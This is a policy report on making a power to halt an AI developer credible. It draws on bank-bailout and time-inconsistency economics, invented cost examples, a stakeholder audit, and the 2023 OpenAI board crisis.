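# Designing a power to halt an AI developer that will still be used when halting looks ruinous

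## The power to halt an AI developer and who holds it

Several bodies have the legal power to stop all or part of what an advanced AI developer does. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a safety committee can block the release of a model. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial stake can remove most of the directors. Governments and courts also have powers. Suppose one of these bodies decides that a model is too dangerous to keep running and prepares to order the company to switch it off. Engineers warn that they will resign. Investors say the next funding round will collapse, and cloud suppliers say they will sell the computing capacity to someone else. Hospitals and banks that rely on the model every day say they cannot operate without it. All of them say that switching it off would do more harm than good, and some of them could make that true. Under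 this pressure, the body may not use its power, even though it still has the legal right to do so.

### What a halt stops

A halt is an order that stops some or all of a developer's activity, and a halt power is the legal ability to give such an order. Halts vary enormously in size. Running roughly from the narrowest to the widest:

- Withdrawing one model takes a service away from people who already use it. The developer loses the revenue, and its customers have to move to an older model or to a rival's. The developer still has the model, so it can restore access quickly. Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models under a US government order on 12 June 2026 and, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), finished restoring access on 1 July. Customers who leave in the meantime may not come back.
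- Stopping a release usually costs less than a withdrawal, because nobody depends on the model yet. The developer loses expected sales and perhaps a lead over its rivals. To reverse the decision it releases the model later, as OpenAI did in July 2026 with GPT-5.6, which it had held back at the government's request.
- Pausing a training run (the long computation that produces a model) leaves expensive chips idle unless the developer can find other work for them. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, so they can normally resume from the last copy, but they cannot get the time back. OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).
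- Stopping internal use of a model hurts projects that pose no danger themselves, since developers use their newest models to build the next ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads that company's share prospectus as making this loop its core business plan. Customers notice nothing, so the step is easy to undo and also hard for an outsider to verify. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in early August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). By 1 September the company was describing, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the stronger safeguards it would attach to a release.
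- Replacing management switches off no machine at all. The company loses its leaders and perhaps the loyalty of its staff. In law the holder can reappoint the people it dismissed, but the reversal can cost the holder its own seat, as it did for most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.
- Taking over or breaking up the company removes control from its owners and leaves the holder running a business whose specialists are free to walk out. This is close to irreversible. Once teams have scattered and new owners have the assets, nobody can put the old company back together.

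OpenAI's August pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop this kind of work and restart it within weeks. But management chose the pauses itself, so they are weak evidence that a board or a government could impose the same pause on managers who opposed it.

The cost of a halt has two parts. The direct cost is the loss that a halt causes even if nobody reacts to it, such as lost revenue and lost service. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day, so a week without any sales would cost roughly $1.3 billion. The company has also committed to around $800 billion of computing capacity, which it would presumably still have to pay for during a halt.

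The reaction cost is the further loss caused by how staff, investors, suppliers, customers and others respond to the halt. It does not have to grow with the direct cost. Dismissing one executive has almost no direct cost, yet the reaction at OpenAI reversed the board's decision in four days. The reaction cost also depends on choices that people have not made yet. Before a halt, they can threaten to react without having lost anything themselves, and a designer can try to change what they will choose.

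### Who can order one

Four main kinds of body can hold the power to halt an AI developer. A company's board directs the business, so it can refuse a release, pause work or dismiss the chief executive. A trust or foundation that stands above the company usually acts indirectly, by choosing the directors. A regulator or minister can give the company orders, as far as a statute allows. A court can order a developer to stop when someone with the right to sue asks it to, and can also cancel a halt that another holder has ordered.

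According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. A company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, puts the trust's share at four of seven seats. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told him that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. The trust could therefore halt development only indirectly, by replacing directors, who would then have to instruct management. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

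OpenAI's equivalent is more direct. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. These terms date from the company's restructuring in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which is otherwise critical of the outcome, counts the committee's power among the most important improvements. Normally, though, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to overrule a decision management has already made.

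The committee's independence is open to doubt. Nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board (Fortune, 2026). The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require only two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

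Among governments, the European Union has the clearest written power. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce such requests with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the office prefers to start with technical dialogue with the company and keeps harder measures for cases where dialogue is not enough.

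The United States has no equivalent. Perez finds no American AI-specific law that lets anyone halt a system in operation, though one bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security do so in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The Commerce Department based the June order on export-control law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis plausible but far from settled, because it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. War on the Rocks reported that within two weeks Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had sued to overturn the order. Whoever holds the power to halt a developer can therefore be sued by a party the halt was not aimed at.

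### Lawful, possible, and chosen

Someone will halt an AI developer only if they have the legal power to do so, a halt is technically possible, and they choose to use that power. This report is about the third condition, which people often neglect by treating the first two as sufficient.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that the party with technical control over a shutdown may not be the developer. Different parties control the chips, the data centre and the network, and a broader shutdown disrupts more unrelated activity. Cutting the electricity is the bluntest measure and among the least dependable. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it fast enough, and on-site backup power might keep the machines running anyway. If private firms would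 not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go through the courts.

Perez has tried to measure how often law and technology are to blame when nobody stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models independently code about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analyzed, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, legal authority was mostly what was lacking for informational, economic and societal harms, and technical capacity was mostly what was lacking for physical harms and for systems that act on their own. The results help show that legal power and technical means fail in different kinds of cases. They are less useful for studying someone who has both and declines to act, because Perez sorts the failures by which of the two was missing.

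*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. It distinguishes technical control, which concerns whether people can in fact monitor or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. It also separates the ability to check from the authority to stop, since outside evaluators can examine a model and warn about it without being able to halt anything. These requirements are a good start, but someone who met all of them, and was not on the company's payroll, could still decide against a halt because of the damage likely to follow from the reaction, including resignations.

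### Credibility, and two ways to fail

A halt power is credible when the people it is meant to influence expect its holder to use it once its conditions are met. A charter or statute alone cannot create that expectation. If managers expect a halt whenever a model fails a safety test, they have good reason to fix the model first, and the holder may never have to act. Managers who expect the holder to give way can treat the test as a formality.

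This makes an unused power hard to interpret. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and they want organisations to admit openly when theirs is in that position. That seems right as a disclosure rule. But a lack of halts is ambiguous evidence, because a power can go unused for years whether everyone believes in it or nobody does. Only a test, or a case in which the conditions for halting were plainly met, can show which is true.

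A halt power can fail because its holder doesn't use it when needed or uses it without good reason. Perez illustrates both failures with the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. The button was marked and working, and anyone was allowed to press it. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause is also dangerous, because a sudden stop can injure riders. The people who passed the man risked almost nothing by pressing the button. A board that halts a large AI developer risks the company, and often its own position, so it would probably hesitate more.

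The June 2026 order may be an example of the opposite failure. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around the model's safeguards that amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The facts are murky on the public record, as Rozenshtein said. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) complains more generally that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. The worry extends to private holders of such power. One law professor, whose paper Fortune describes, argues that these guardians have hurt both investors and the mission they were there to protect.

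These failures are hard to prevent together, since removing obstacles to a justified halt tends to remove obstacles to an unjustified one. They are also connected. If a minister orders halts on a whim, a developer gains little by meeting the stated conditions, and the power loses much of its influence over the developer's behavior.

### Why banks are the closest precedent

Bank regulators have faced a version of this problem for decades. A government announces that it will not rescue large banks, because bankers who expect a rescue take bigger risks. Then a large bank gets into trouble, depositors and trading partners start pulling money out of other banks, and ministers hear that letting this one fail will take down the payment system. A rescue now looks less harmful than keeping the promise. Bankers foresee this, so the promise does little to restrain them. A halt power over an AI developer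 works in much the same way. The holder promises to do something harsh, good conduct beforehand depends on people believing the promise, and the time to carry it out may be exactly when doing so looks most ruinous. Governments have also created legal procedures to make refusing a bank rescue bearable, and real bank failures have tested whether they will use them. The comparison is weaker in one respect, which is that a failing bank runs out of money, so its regulator has to act soon. An AI developer facing a halt may be profitable, popular and growing, and a holder who does nothing will probably see no immediate collapse, so the promise to halt is, if anything, harder to keep.

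## Why a halt that was promised may not be carried out

Time inconsistency arises when the best policy to promise in advance is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. It can affect even an honest, well-informed and public-spirited holder of the power to halt, so appointing better people may not solve it.

### The promise and the moment

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it says it will not pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are up, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build there, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

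The general argument needs only two periods. The government sets a policy in each period, π₁ and then π₂, and people make a decision in each, x₁ and then x₂. Social welfare, S, depends on all four. People look ahead when they choose x₁, so their choice depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. A government that fixes both policies at the start takes this into account. A government that waits until the second period does not, because x₁ has already happened. It leaves out this term:

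(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the multiplication sign is how much the later policy changes early behavior. The part in square brackets is what that change is worth to society, both directly and through its effect on later behavior. Unless their product, the missing term, is zero, the government will want to depart from its original plan. With a halt power, x₁ is the developer's spending on safety and π₂ is the decision whether to halt. The missing term is likely to be large, since much of the reason for having the power is to make developers careful.

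Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal, and that the policymaker knows what each policy will do and weighs the whole future correctly at every step. But nothing makes a later policymaker count the effect of its choice on what people did earlier, when they were guessing what it would choose. Abandoning the promised policy each time can also bring no gain. In their main example, a central bank tries to cut unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. People learn to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

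Some promises survive even when society would gain by breaking them. Once a product has been invented, society would gain by cancelling its patent and letting everyone make it, yet hardly anyone proposes this. One likely reason is that the patent's owner would lose money and could go to court. Few people have a comparable stake in seeing a halt carried out. Those it protects are scattered, and most will never know they were at risk.

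### The same problem in rescues of firms

Chari and Kehoe (2016), in *A Proposal to Eliminate the Distortions Caused by Bailouts*, apply the argument to governments that rescue failing firms. The actors are managers, the lenders who finance their firms, and a well-meaning government. They move in this order:

1. Firms choose how large to be, how much to borrow and how much risk to take. Managers decide how hard to work at staying out of trouble.
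2. Some firms do badly and cannot pay their lenders.
3. The government either lets them go bankrupt or buys up their debts on easier terms.

By the third step, the firms have already taken their risks, so a rescue seems to avoid the cost of the bankruptcies without distorting anything. But because managers and lenders expect a rescue, firms borrow too much and managers take too little care, which makes bankruptcies more likely. *Bailouts, time inconsistency, and optimal regulation* (2016) makes this argument and concludes that rescues can make an efficient market inefficient.

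Chari and Kehoe do not think a law against rescues would help, because a government facing widespread bankruptcies would find a way around it. They are also wary of the orderly liquidation authority, the US power created in 2010 to take over a large failing financial company outside ordinary bankruptcy. It puts losses on lenders instead of taxpayers, which removes part of the distortion. But firms still grow too large, because none of them considers how much it adds to the problem the authority will have to handle. They would instead limit firms' debt relative to their equity and tax their size, at levels that leave the government no reason to intervene in a crisis.

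They assume, for the sake of argument, that the authority would promptly impose losses on lenders. Cochrane (2016), in *Chari and Kehoe on Bailouts*, doubts this. He suspects that officials would rescue large creditors again when those creditors were screaming at them over the phone.

A board or minister can let a developer carry on just by not signing an order, which is easier than rescuing a bank, where ministers have to find money and defend spending it.

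### What the holder weighs

A holder who judges each case on its merits will halt a developer only if the expected harm avoided is greater than the direct cost plus the reaction cost. The decision can depend heavily on the reaction cost, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a test finds a dangerous flaw in a model, and halting the developer would remove a 2% chance of a $5 trillion loss. The expected harm avoided is then $100 billion. The direct cost of the halt is $60 billion, and the reaction cost could be anything from nothing to $190 billion.

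| Invented example, in billions of dollars | Nobody reacts | Everyone reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | 60 | 60 |
| Reaction cost | 0 | 190 |
| Total cost of the halt | 60 | 250 |
| Expected harm avoided | 100 | 100 |
| Holder's decision | Halt | No halt |

The danger, the evidence and the legal power are the same in both columns. The holder can tolerate a reaction cost of up to $40 billion, about a fifth of the maximum. If the reaction is all or nothing, the holder will go ahead with the halt only if it thinks the chance of a full reaction is below about 21%.

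In the same example, a halt with no reaction is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 1.2%. With a full reaction, that threshold rises to 5%. Between those figures, the decision depends on how other people will respond to the halt, so someone who wants to prevent it can try to influence that response without disputing the evidence of danger.

### What the developer does beforehand

Suppose the developer could have installed a safeguard for $5 billion before the test. Without it, there is a 25% chance of a finding that warrants a halt, and a halt would cost the owners $80 billion. (Their loss can exceed the direct cost to society because some of the business they lose goes to rivals.) If the owners are sure that a finding will lead to a halt, their expected loss without the safeguard is $20 billion, so they pay the $5 billion. If they are sure that the holder won't order a halt,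 the safeguard saves them nothing and they leave it out.

In this example, the owners will install the safeguard if they think there is more than a 25% chance that the holder will act on a finding. The power can therefore still do some good where safeguards are cheap, even if the owners doubt it will be used. If the safeguard cost $15 billion, they would need to put the chance above 75%. If it cost more than $20 billion, they would not install it even if they were certain of a halt.

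The same figures show the time inconsistency. Assume that the safeguard always works. If the developer believes the promise, society pays $5 billion for the safeguard and there is never a halt. If the developer doesn't believe it, there is a 25% chance of a finding, after which the holder expects a full reaction and does not order a halt. Society is then left with an expected loss of $100 billion, or $25 billion on average across all cases. The promise is therefore worth $20 billion in advance, but after a finding, keeping it would cost $150 billion more than the harm it avoided.

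Developers might welcome a promise that binds them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two players who both invest in an AI technology, and finds cases in which regulation makes the technology safer and leaves both players better off. The players benefit because regulation lets them rely on agreements they made before investing, and they would be willing to pay for it. In other cases regulation harms both players and the technology, so a weak power to halt could be worse than none.

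### How beliefs can settle the outcome

When a developer is halted, an engineer's decision to stay or leave depends on what she expects her colleagues to do. If she expects them to stay, the company will probably recover, and she has good reason to stay too. If she expects them to leave, she has reason to find another job before they do, because the company would have few staff left and her shares would be worth very little. Lenders can reason the same way about whether to renew a loan. Depositors in a bank run face the same problem, since each may be content to leave money in the bank as long as the others do.

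*Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models this process among skilled employees who are hard to replace. Each departure worsens the firm's prospects, which can lead to further departures. In the invented example, either column of the table can therefore come true because people expect it to. The halt costs $60 billion if everyone expects the others to stay, and the holder orders it. But if everyone expects many employees to leave at once, the holder foresees a cost of $250 billion and does not order the halt.

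The developer's preparations can also produce two outcomes. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, study banks, the savers who fund them and a central bank, over three dates:

- At date 0, the banks decide how much to invest and how much of their cash to keep available for an emergency. Keeping more means investing less.
- At date 1, a crisis may strike. If it does, the banks need fresh money to finish their projects, and the central bank chooses an interest rate. A low rate helps them borrow, at savers' expense.
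- At date 2, the projects that the banks managed to keep going pay out.

If the central bank could bind itself at date 0, it would rule out a rescue, and the banks would keep enough cash to survive a crisis. If it decides at date 1, the result may depend on what the banks expected. Banks that expect no rescue keep enough cash, so the central bank has no reason to cut the rate when the crisis comes. Banks that expect a rescue invest as much as they can and keep no cash. Only an extreme rate cut can then save them, and making that cut is the central bank's best choice. Both outcomes are possible when the benefit of saving a group of banks with no cash is at least as large as the damage the extreme cut does to the rest of the economy.

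A developer that expects to be halted one day can prepare in a similar way. It can keep an older or weaker model to go on serving users, hold enough cash to pay its staff, and negotiate computing contracts that allow for a pause. A developer that expects never to be halted has little reason to spend money on this, and may encourage hospitals and banks to build their work around its newest model. It may do so only to save money, without plotting against the holder, but the result is a company that is too damaging to halt.

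In Farhi and Tirole's model, outcomes in which the central bank rescues banks become easier to sustain as banks get larger and as the central bank gives more weight to the people who depend on them. Dávila and Walther (2019), in *Does Size Matter?*, find that large banks borrow more than small ones because they know that their choices affect whether a rescue happens. This effect seems likely to be stronger for a leading AI developer, which knows that its contracts and its customers' habits largely determine how much harm a halt would do.

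Farhi and Tirole propose requiring every bank to keep a minimum amount of cash available, which leaves the tough outcome as the only one. They warn that subsidizing those reserves would backfire in their model, because banks would use the subsidy to grow. A designer should perhaps be similarly careful about paying developers to prepare for a halt.

### When people act before the halt

People who expect a halt may also leave before it comes. Schilling (2017), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, studies this in banks facing resolution, in which an authority takes over a failing bank and imposes losses on its owners and creditors. In the model, the regulator announces how many withdrawals it will tolerate before stepping in, and it always keeps its word. Each depositor then receives a slightly inaccurate private signal about the quality of the bank's assets and decides whether to withdraw.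 The bank sells assets early, at a loss, to pay those who leave. When withdrawals reach the announced limit, the regulator seizes the remaining assets and freezes the remaining deposits. In the simpler version of the model, it then sells those assets and divides the proceeds among the remaining depositors.

Those depositors always get less than the full value of their deposits. In an invented example, a bank has no deposit insurance and its assets fetch 80 cents on the dollar in a hurried sale. Under Schilling's formula, the trapped depositors get 75 cents on the dollar if the regulator steps in after the bank has sold a quarter of its assets, and about 67 cents if the regulator waits until the bank has sold half.

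Stepping in earlier can make a run more likely. A stricter regulator freezes deposits after a smaller run, so depositors have more reason to fear a freeze and may withdraw on weaker evidence of trouble. Schilling finds that a run is least likely when the regulator tolerates a moderate number of withdrawals, and becomes more likely if the regulator is stricter or more lenient. A very strict regulator can leave the bank less stable than it would be if the regulator never intervened.

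A board that promised to halt its developer at the first sign of danger could face the same difficulty. Engineers and lenders might leave on a rumor of a bad test result, well before the board decided anything. The comparison is imperfect, since depositors in the model care only about their money, while some engineers may agree with the halt and want to help it work. Schilling also holds the bank's investments and debts fixed, which leaves out any effect of the policy on how carefully the bank behaves.

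The practical lesson is to look after the people who stay. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of an earlier version of the work concludes that regulators cannot prevent unwanted runs by intervention policy alone and must pair it with the right amount of deposit insurance. For a developer, the nearest equivalent might be guaranteed pay for staff who remain during a halt. Hoffmann and Vladimirov suggest combining fixed wages with shares that vest over time or a common bonus pool, so that those who remain receive more when others leave. But shares will not persuade staff to stay if they expect the halt to make the shares worthless.

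Schilling's model also qualifies the claim that one power can have two outcomes. If all depositors knew the bank's exact state, they might either run or stay in a middle range of conditions, depending on what they expected of each other. When each has slightly different information, only one outcome remains. Depositors run if their signals about the bank fall below a threshold, and the regulator's policy moves that threshold. Staff and lenders at an AI developer also have partial and differing information, so their response to a halt may be less arbitrary than the bank-run story suggests. That helps a designer, who can try to move the threshold by changing what people expect to get if they stay.

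### Limits of the argument

The decision rule needs a probability, but a harm without precedent has no record from which to calculate one. In the invented example, an expert who puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% would oppose a halt even if nobody reacted to it, while one who puts it at 10% would favor a halt even if everybody did. The harm a halt would do is much easier to document, with contracts, revenue figures and resignation letters. A holder under pressure can settle on the low estimate of disaster and sincerely believe it. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a known way around a model's safeguards was serious or trivial. Multiplying a probability by a loss also treats a 2% chance of losing $5 trillion as no worse than the certain loss of $100 billion, and many people would pay more to avoid the former.

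Agreeing in advance on which findings warrant a halt would help, but Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that it would not be enough, because they find time inconsistency even when nobody disputes the facts.

A holder that expects to face many cases may refuse to give way in order to protect its reputation. In an extension of Farhi and Tirole's model, banks are unsure whether the central bank is tough or soft, and a rescue reveals that it is soft, which encourages more risk-taking later. If banks already think it fairly likely to be tough, a soft central bank will imitate a tough one as long as the benefit of a rescue is smaller than the loss from being found out. But that loss does not grow with the size of the rescue. Suppose giving way would cost the holder in the invented example $50 billion in lost influence over future developers. With a full reaction, halting costs $150 billion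 more than the harm it avoids, so the holder gives way. For a developer one-fifth the size, with every figure except the $50 billion scaled down to match, the gap is $30 billion, so the holder halts. A record of firm action in small cases is therefore weak evidence about what the same holder would do in the largest one.

Reputation probably matters less to a company board than to a regulator. A board oversees one developer and might face a single serious case, after which its members could lose their seats. A regulator that supervises several developers for decades has more to gain from being feared.

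Sometimes it is right to abandon a commitment. Kydland and Prescott remark that it is hard to fault a policymaker who does what is best at each point, and once families are living on the flood plain, the government should build the dam. In the economist Javier Bianchi's *Efficient Bailouts?* (2012), whose model is described in the Minneapolis Fed's *Bailouts Are Good*, bank rescues speed up recovery from a crisis but also encourage risk-taking before it. The best policy in the model generally combines rescues with rules that restrain risk in advance.

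Promising to halt can also be a mistake. Suppose the safeguard in the invented example is imperfect and leaves a 5% chance of a finding. A holder that always kept its word, despite a full reaction, would cost society $17.5 billion on average, including the safeguard. That is still less than the $25 billion society loses when nobody believes the promise. If the chance of a finding were above 8%, keeping the promise would cost more than it saved. Requiring the safeguard by law and never halting would cost only $10 billion in the 5% case, but lawmakers would need to know in advance which safeguard to require, and they would still need some penalty for a developer that refuses.

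All these figures assume that everyone reacts. If the holder could be confident of keeping the cost of the reaction below $40 billion, halting would be the better choice when the time came, and the holder would no longer have to act against its own judgment to keep its promise.

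## Finding out who can make a halt ruinous

To keep the reaction to a halt small, whoever holds the power to halt a developer has to know who would react and what would prompt them. The best evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board removed the chief executive and, despite its clear legal power, gave way to staff and its largest investor in under five days. The board did not pause any model or training run, so the case is a better guide to how a reaction builds than to how people would respond to a halt over safety.

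### Five days at OpenAI

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business at the time. It had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. McCauley later testified that the organization was "structured to resist pressure from investors", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

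Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that for at least a year he had considered replacing Altman, but had seen no chance until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had a board majority. The outside directors asked him for a memo, and he wrote a 52-page one accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it only to those directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard of them.

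- **Friday 17 November.** Four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Their public statement said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and gave no examples. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning, according to its chief executive Satya Nadella, whose testimony is in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.
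- **Saturday 18 November.** Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new company to take in Altman and his followers, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. It would also have bought the OpenAI shares of employees who moved. One co-founder put the cost of that at about $25 billion, as Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) relates. That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled that the talks were extremely brief and ended over practical obstacles.
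- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate their return. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.
- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and Nadella guaranteed a job to anyone else who wanted to leave. The head of Salesforce offered to match their pay, Fortune (2023) reported. Employees circulated a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Nearly 500 had signed by the time of Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end of the day the count was 747 out of 770, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm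 that every signature came from an employee. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** The board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

The employees had money at stake because investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but had not yet paid. Fortune (2023) judged the sale almost certain to fail unless Altman returned. Resigning would normally have meant giving up both that money and a salary. Microsoft's offer replaced the salary, and its plan to buy out their shares might have replaced much of the money from the sale.

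Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and, as Luciano-Adams reports, that it made the threat of a mass departure much more credible. Nadella said he expected people to leave anyway and did not want them to go to Google or start a competitor. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft could act to protect its own investment and, by doing so, make it easier for the staff to carry out their threat.

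Microsoft also had a great deal to protect, as it was an investor in OpenAI, its main supplier of computing power, a customer and a licensee of its technology. GeekWire reported that Nadella described the partnership in court as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". After the dismissal, Nadella objected to two candidates for the new board because of their links to Microsoft's competitors, though he said OpenAI could have ignored him.

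### Would better preparation have saved the decision?

The board may have lost because staff and investors had so much at stake that no explanation would have satisfied them, or because it handled the dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board, and the summary OpenAI published in March 2024 mostly supports the second view. According to the summary, the old board acted within its broad discretion but in a hurry, without telling key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. It did not expect to destabilize the company.

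Sutskever gave a similar account in his deposition, calling the process rushed and blaming the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He also admitted that much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him, and that he had not checked it with the other people involved. Murati was soon in touch with Altman, whom she had replaced. When he texted to ask how things were going, she answered "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

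Nadella testified that he could not get a straight answer from the directors about their reasons. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". If a board publishes nothing, anyone willing to phone employees can give them a version of events that goes unanswered.

I would not put the whole failure down to poor handling, though, and a designer shouldn't either.

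Giving notice would have had drawbacks too. Microsoft had its papers ready within a day of being surprised, so with a week's warning it could have made every employee an offer before the board voted. A fuller explanation would not have saved the share sale either. A better-prepared board might have told Microsoft an hour beforehand, published its evidence the same day, and chosen a successor who was sure to stay. That would probably have won over some of the 747, but nobody can say whether it would have been enough of them.

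The evidence has gaps. The new board commissioned the WilmerHale review but released only a summary, which says the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Luciano-Adams, however, reports that the directors' reasons included concerns about safety protocols. The trial did not settle this, because in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Whatever the directors' reasons, nobody had asked the employees to accept a loss because of a danger they could examine for themselves. Some might have backed a halt on those terms. Altman said in a podcast interview, quoted by California Insider, that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

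### How to run the audit

A stakeholder audit examines what each group affected by a halt could do in response, how fast it could act, how much acting would hurt the group itself, and whether it can commit in advance to acting. The harm to the group itself matters most for judging a threat, since people seldom carry out threats that would hurt them badly. Advance commitment matters because a reaction already written into a contract will happen even if everyone involved would rather it didn't.

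The answers below are general judgments, to be replaced with the terms of real contracts.

| Group | What it can do | How fast | Cost to itself | Commitment in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resign together, or refuse to carry out the halt | Days | High, unless someone offers jobs and replaces lost shares | Weak: a signed letter binds nobody |
| Shareholders | Withhold new money, sue, use any votes they have | Weeks to months | A fall in the value of their own shares | Partial, through conditions on funding |
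| Lenders | Demand early repayment, refuse to renew | Days after a default | Low if they hold security or a guarantee | Strong, in the loan agreement |
| Compute suppliers | Give the capacity to another buyer | The notice period | Low while other buyers are waiting | Strong, in the supply contract |
| Customers | Move to a rival | Hours to months | Low for simple uses, high for systems built around one model | Weak: they are many and scattered |
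| Governments that use the models | Countermand the halt, demand an exemption, sue | Days by order, months by statute | Political blame if harm follows | Partial, through contracts and law |
| Stock market investors | Sell shares in the developer and its suppliers | Minutes | Losses on what they sell | None: nobody decides for all of them |

The OpenAI case suggests that the auditor should answer the questions twice for each group, first assuming that everyone else stays and then assuming that everyone else leaves. If the answers differ, the group is likely to follow others, and the auditor should look for whoever could prompt it to leave. OpenAI's staff were in that position, and Microsoft had the means to draw them away. An auditor who looked only at the employees' own finances would have underestimated the danger.

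A company that belongs to several groups also needs its own entry. Microsoft's interests as an investor, supplier and customer all favored the same outcome, and it could act on all of them at once.

Reactions to a halt are stronger just before a share sale, a funding round or the renewal of a large contract. The dates are often known months ahead, so the holder can identify the risky periods in advance, even if it cannot always wait for them to pass. The holder also needs access to the contracts. A board can demand them from management, but a trust or regulator may need an explicit right to see them.

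### What the figures show

**Staff.** OpenAI had 770 employees in 2023 and has about 4,500 now. The $25 billion that Microsoft might have paid for their shares in 2023 was 29% of the company's value at the time. The same fraction of OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion would be nearly $250 billion, so a rescuer would struggle to make everybody the same offer. But a rival could hire just the few hundred people who know how to train the next model, and losing them might do most of the damage that losing the whole staff would.

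Anthropic's employees are in a similar position. Mowshowitz titled one part of his notes on the prospectus "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing the slogan OpenAI's staff posted during the crisis. Existing shareholders also plan to sell in the offering, according to the prospectus, so a halt shortly before it would again threaten a sale that people were counting on.

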